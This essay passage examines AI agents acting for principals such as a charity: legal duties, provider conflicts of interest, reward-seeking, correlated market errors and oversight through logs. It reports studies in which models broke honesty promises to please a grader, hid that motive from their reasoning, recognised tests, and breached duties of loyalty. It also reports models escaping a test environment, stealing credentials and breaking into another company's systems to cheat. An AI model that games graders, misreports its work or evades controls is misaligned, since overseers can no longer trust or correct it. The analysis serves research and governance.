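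Language models have since become fairly good at the prediction. Nay (2023) suggested in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* that instructions to AI could invoke legal standards such as fiduciary duty, which cover far more than anyone could write out. OpenAI's newest model at the time correctly answered 78% of questions based on US court opinions about fiduciary duties. Its predecessor managed 73%, and a model from 2020 only 27%, which was worse than guessing.

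A more recent study, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), asked 26 models and 500 people to judge how reasonable conduct was in legal scenarios. The models' answers differed measurably from people's but often stayed within the human range. The models tended to favour governments and corporations, and their answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) argues that models are already reliable enough for careful use in legal practice. The bias towards corporations could still matter if an agent has to decide how hard to press a consumer's complaint against a company.

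The evidence is worse on whether AI agents act on these standards. Liu turned five duties from agency law, including loyalty, confidentiality and staying within one's authority, into automatic checks on records of the negotiations. The models succeeded without breaching the main duties in 6% to 75% of cases. A rule-based program managed 92%, so the task was feasible. The models breached at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached, which a principal who checked only whether she got a deal would have missed. In an older test of 11 models on financial tasks, *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that all fell short on fiduciary alignment and disclosure.

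These studies used different models and tasks, so their results can't be used to measure how far agents' conduct lags behind their judgement. Liu tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the leading commercial models may do better. Still, an agent that can recognise a breach of duty in a court case won't necessarily avoid committing one.

In some areas, AI agents may also have little custom to learn. Trustees and investment managers can draw on centuries of court cases. A charity's AI agent can borrow some customs from human fundraisers, but those fundraisers never had to settle how many strangers one recruiter may contact in an afternoon when it is possible to contact a million.

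### Whose side is the agent on?

An AI agent may also serve the company that built it. In their brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that books an expensive hotel affiliated with its provider and never mentions a cheaper one with better reviews. They also show that Amazon has a commercial incentive for its shopping agents to favour its advertising partners, but they offer no evidence that the agents do so.

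Human managers have similar conflicts, as Schwab's cash allocations showed, but they owe their clients a duty of loyalty, and software can't owe that duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to impose it on developers under existing agency law, because it requires the principal to control the agent directly. They want Congress to impose the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with fields such as finance and healthcare. Those companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that might influence the agent, avoid steering users towards their own products against the users' interests, and get consent before using users' data for anything except the user's task.

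This would supply a legal condition rather than a technical one. It would be hard to enforce, because a user who never sees the cheaper hotel has no reason to complain, and her loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. The brief therefore recommends that companies also report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A Senate bill, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would ban agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense.

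### Pleasing the grader

Even an agent whose provider has no conflict of interest may have learned the wrong aim. During reinforcement learning, developers often use an automated grader to score a model's work. The model may learn to do what the developer wants, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Developers can't tell the two apart as long as the grader rewards what they want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and others learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by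 breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward completion | Broke it when the grader seemed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. A principal who tested it with an honest grader would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time.

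These weren't the models OpenAI released, and o3 is now old, so we can't infer from the figures how often current agents behave this way. Safety training may help, but Højmark and colleagues warn that it may only teach a model what graders reward in particular situations. Trial periods have another weakness, because a model may recognise a test and choose its answer accordingly, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did in one of the researchers' examples.

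A human manager may also care more about the quarterly report than about the client. But the client can ask former clients and colleagues how the manager behaved when nobody was checking. The charity has no such references for a model released last month. It also can't retrain copies of the model to run this experiment itself, so it would have to rely on the developer to run such tests and publish the results.

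### Many managers or one?

Suppose 100 human managers each have an independent 5% chance of misreading a new clause. About five will misread it, and more than 15 almost never will. If 100 copies of one AI agent have the same 5% chance but all read the clause the same way, either all of them will misread it or none will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the agent misreads the clause, the clients of all 100 copies are affected at once.

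This matters most in markets, where one agent's sale lowers the price for the others. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a market can work well even if individual traders are naive, provided their errors are independent, which may not be true of agents that run on the same model. Using several models has limited benefit. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) measures how closely models' trades still agree after removing the part explained by each model's usual response to market conditions. Adding more agents can't remove this agreement.

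Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, calculates how many independent investors a very large population of AI agents is really worth:

effective number = 1 / [(1 − *h*) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*)]

Here *h* is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from their individual clients, ρ is the share of the rest that all models have in common, and *H* is the sum of the squared market shares of the model providers. Kohli sets *h* at 0.4 and ρ at 0.48. In September 2026 one provider had about 80% of chatbot use, which makes *H* about 0.66, so the effective number is

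1 / [0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66)] ≈ 2.0

Millions of clients would have only as much variety in their views as two investors. Even with a vast number of equally small providers, *H* would fall to zero but the effective number of investors would rise only to about 3.5.

Such uniform views mostly didn't cause market crashes when Kohli simulated AI agents managing portfolios of 20 large US shares. Agents that shared an opinion usually sold one share to buy another, which moved individual prices but not the whole market. Market-wide selling happened mainly because many agents followed automated rules to cut their holdings when volatility rose or losses reached a threshold, which made them sell at about the same time.

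The next table shows how several remedies change the size of a severe five-day fall caused by the agents when they manage 5% of the market. Without a remedy, this fall was about 1.4% in Kohli's main comparison.

| Remedy | Change in the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equally large model providers | No measurable change |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Give agents different risk thresholds and settings | −52% |
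| Cap the agents' trading when it becomes unusually heavy | −35% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients. In Kohli's replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points without the remedy and by about 2.5 points with it. The agents didn't deepen the slower fall of 2008, because they sold early and started buying again before the market reached its lowest point.

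The simulated agents followed fixed rules and weren't language models. Kohli assumed that half of them targeted a level of volatility and that 30% cut their holdings after large losses, so synchronised selling mattered partly because of these assumptions. Real language models might also all decide to leave the stock market at once. The simulation gives some idea of the effect. When Kohli fed every provider the same false bad news, the market fell by about 1.2%, however many providers there were.

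Variety did help when the error affected only one provider. The same false news caused a fall of about 1.05% when it reached the provider with 80% of the agents, but only 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers. This fits the argument of *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) that using different models can protect against an attack that works on every copy of one model. Gong's *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) argues that the danger depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them.

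Neither the charity nor the business owner can do much about this alone. A rule to sell after a 15% loss may be sensible for her but harmful when a million other clients follow it too. Outside finance, agents rarely affect one another through prices, but they can still send too many messages to the same people. If 500 charities use the same model and their agents all decide to buy the same list of addresses, each person on it could receive 1,000 messages without any agent exceeding its limit of two per person.

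### What AI agents make easier

An AI agent's actions are easier to record than a human manager's. A principal can have every payment, message and file access recorded as it happens, in a log that the agent can't edit. Stephen Leech allegedly exploited the delay between telephoning an order and assigning it to a client, and a good log would expose such a delay immediately.

A developer can also repeat tests on an AI agent. Liu tested agents in 252 bargaining situations, each against seven different tactics. A human negotiator would remember earlier attempts and get bored, but software can start afresh each time. The developer can then correct any fault the tests reveal in every copy, so uniformity has an advantage too.

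Finally, she can enforce many limits in code. Investment firms already do this for trades, but a human manager can still get around these limits by phoning a broker or altering a report. An AI agent can act only through the accounts and tools it can reach, so the limit on the charity's payment card holds even if the agent tries to spend more.

These advantages are considerable, but they depend on secure systems and on someone examining the records. Genasci Smith and colleagues report OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its models had escaped from a test environment, stolen credentials and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on the test. A log is also a more reliable record of what an agent did than of why it did it. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them in its written reasoning.

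### Must the agent share the goal?

A principal could treat an AI agent as a stranger and rely entirely on limits, or she could want it to adopt her goal as its own. The law expects human agents to adopt the principal's goal. Kolt cites the standard American summary of agency law, under which an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare giving an AI system its principal's full aims to selling a business to the person who runs it, who then has a reason to care about every consequence.

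The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, from articles in 1992 and 1993, helps to clarify what adopting a goal involves. Suppose two neighbours paint a house together. On this account, they share an intention if each intends that they paint it together, each intends to do this through the other's intention and through plans that fit together, and both know all of this. Their reasons may differ, since one may want a prettier street and the other may enjoy painting. But if one insists on painting the whole house red and the other insists on blue, their plans don't fit and they don't share the intention.

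An agent that only respects its limits would buy the charity's list of email addresses, because no clause forbids it. An agent that cares only about recruiting volunteers might buy the list and also try to get around the spending limit. It has adopted the charity's goal in a sense, but it doesn't share the director's intention. Bratman gives the example of someone who intends to go to New York with another person, and plans to do so by throwing them into the boot of a car. To share an intention, each person must act through the other's will rather than bypass it. To share the director's intention, an agent under a mandate must therefore accept her limits and her right to change her mind, as well as care about volunteers.

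Bratman explains intentions largely by what they do in planning, such as ruling out incompatible actions and prompting a search for means, so we don't need to settle whether software has a mind. The director needs an agent whose plans respond to her purpose in these ways, including in situations the mandate doesn't cover.

It is harder to meet the requirement that both sides know about the shared intention. A good record doesn't prove that the agent has adopted the director's goal, since an agent trying to please its grader could have the same record. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest looking at whether the agent asks for guidance. An agent gives up more by letting a person decide if its aims differ from hers, so a willingness to ask is some evidence that their aims match. But an agent could ask 30 questions about photographs and none about the email list, so the director has to consider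 what it asks about as well as how often.

The director may not need an agent that fully shares her goal. In the delegation model, a client can benefit from a manager who wants something different, provided the permitted range excludes the worst choices. She can therefore ask what would happen if the agent did the most harmful thing its permissions allow. If it can only spend $20,000 and send each person two messages, the charity might lose the money and annoy many of its neighbours, which it could probably survive. If the agent could also open the volunteers' background checks, it could do harm that a refund wouldn't repair, and three months of good behaviour wouldn't be enough reason to give it that access.
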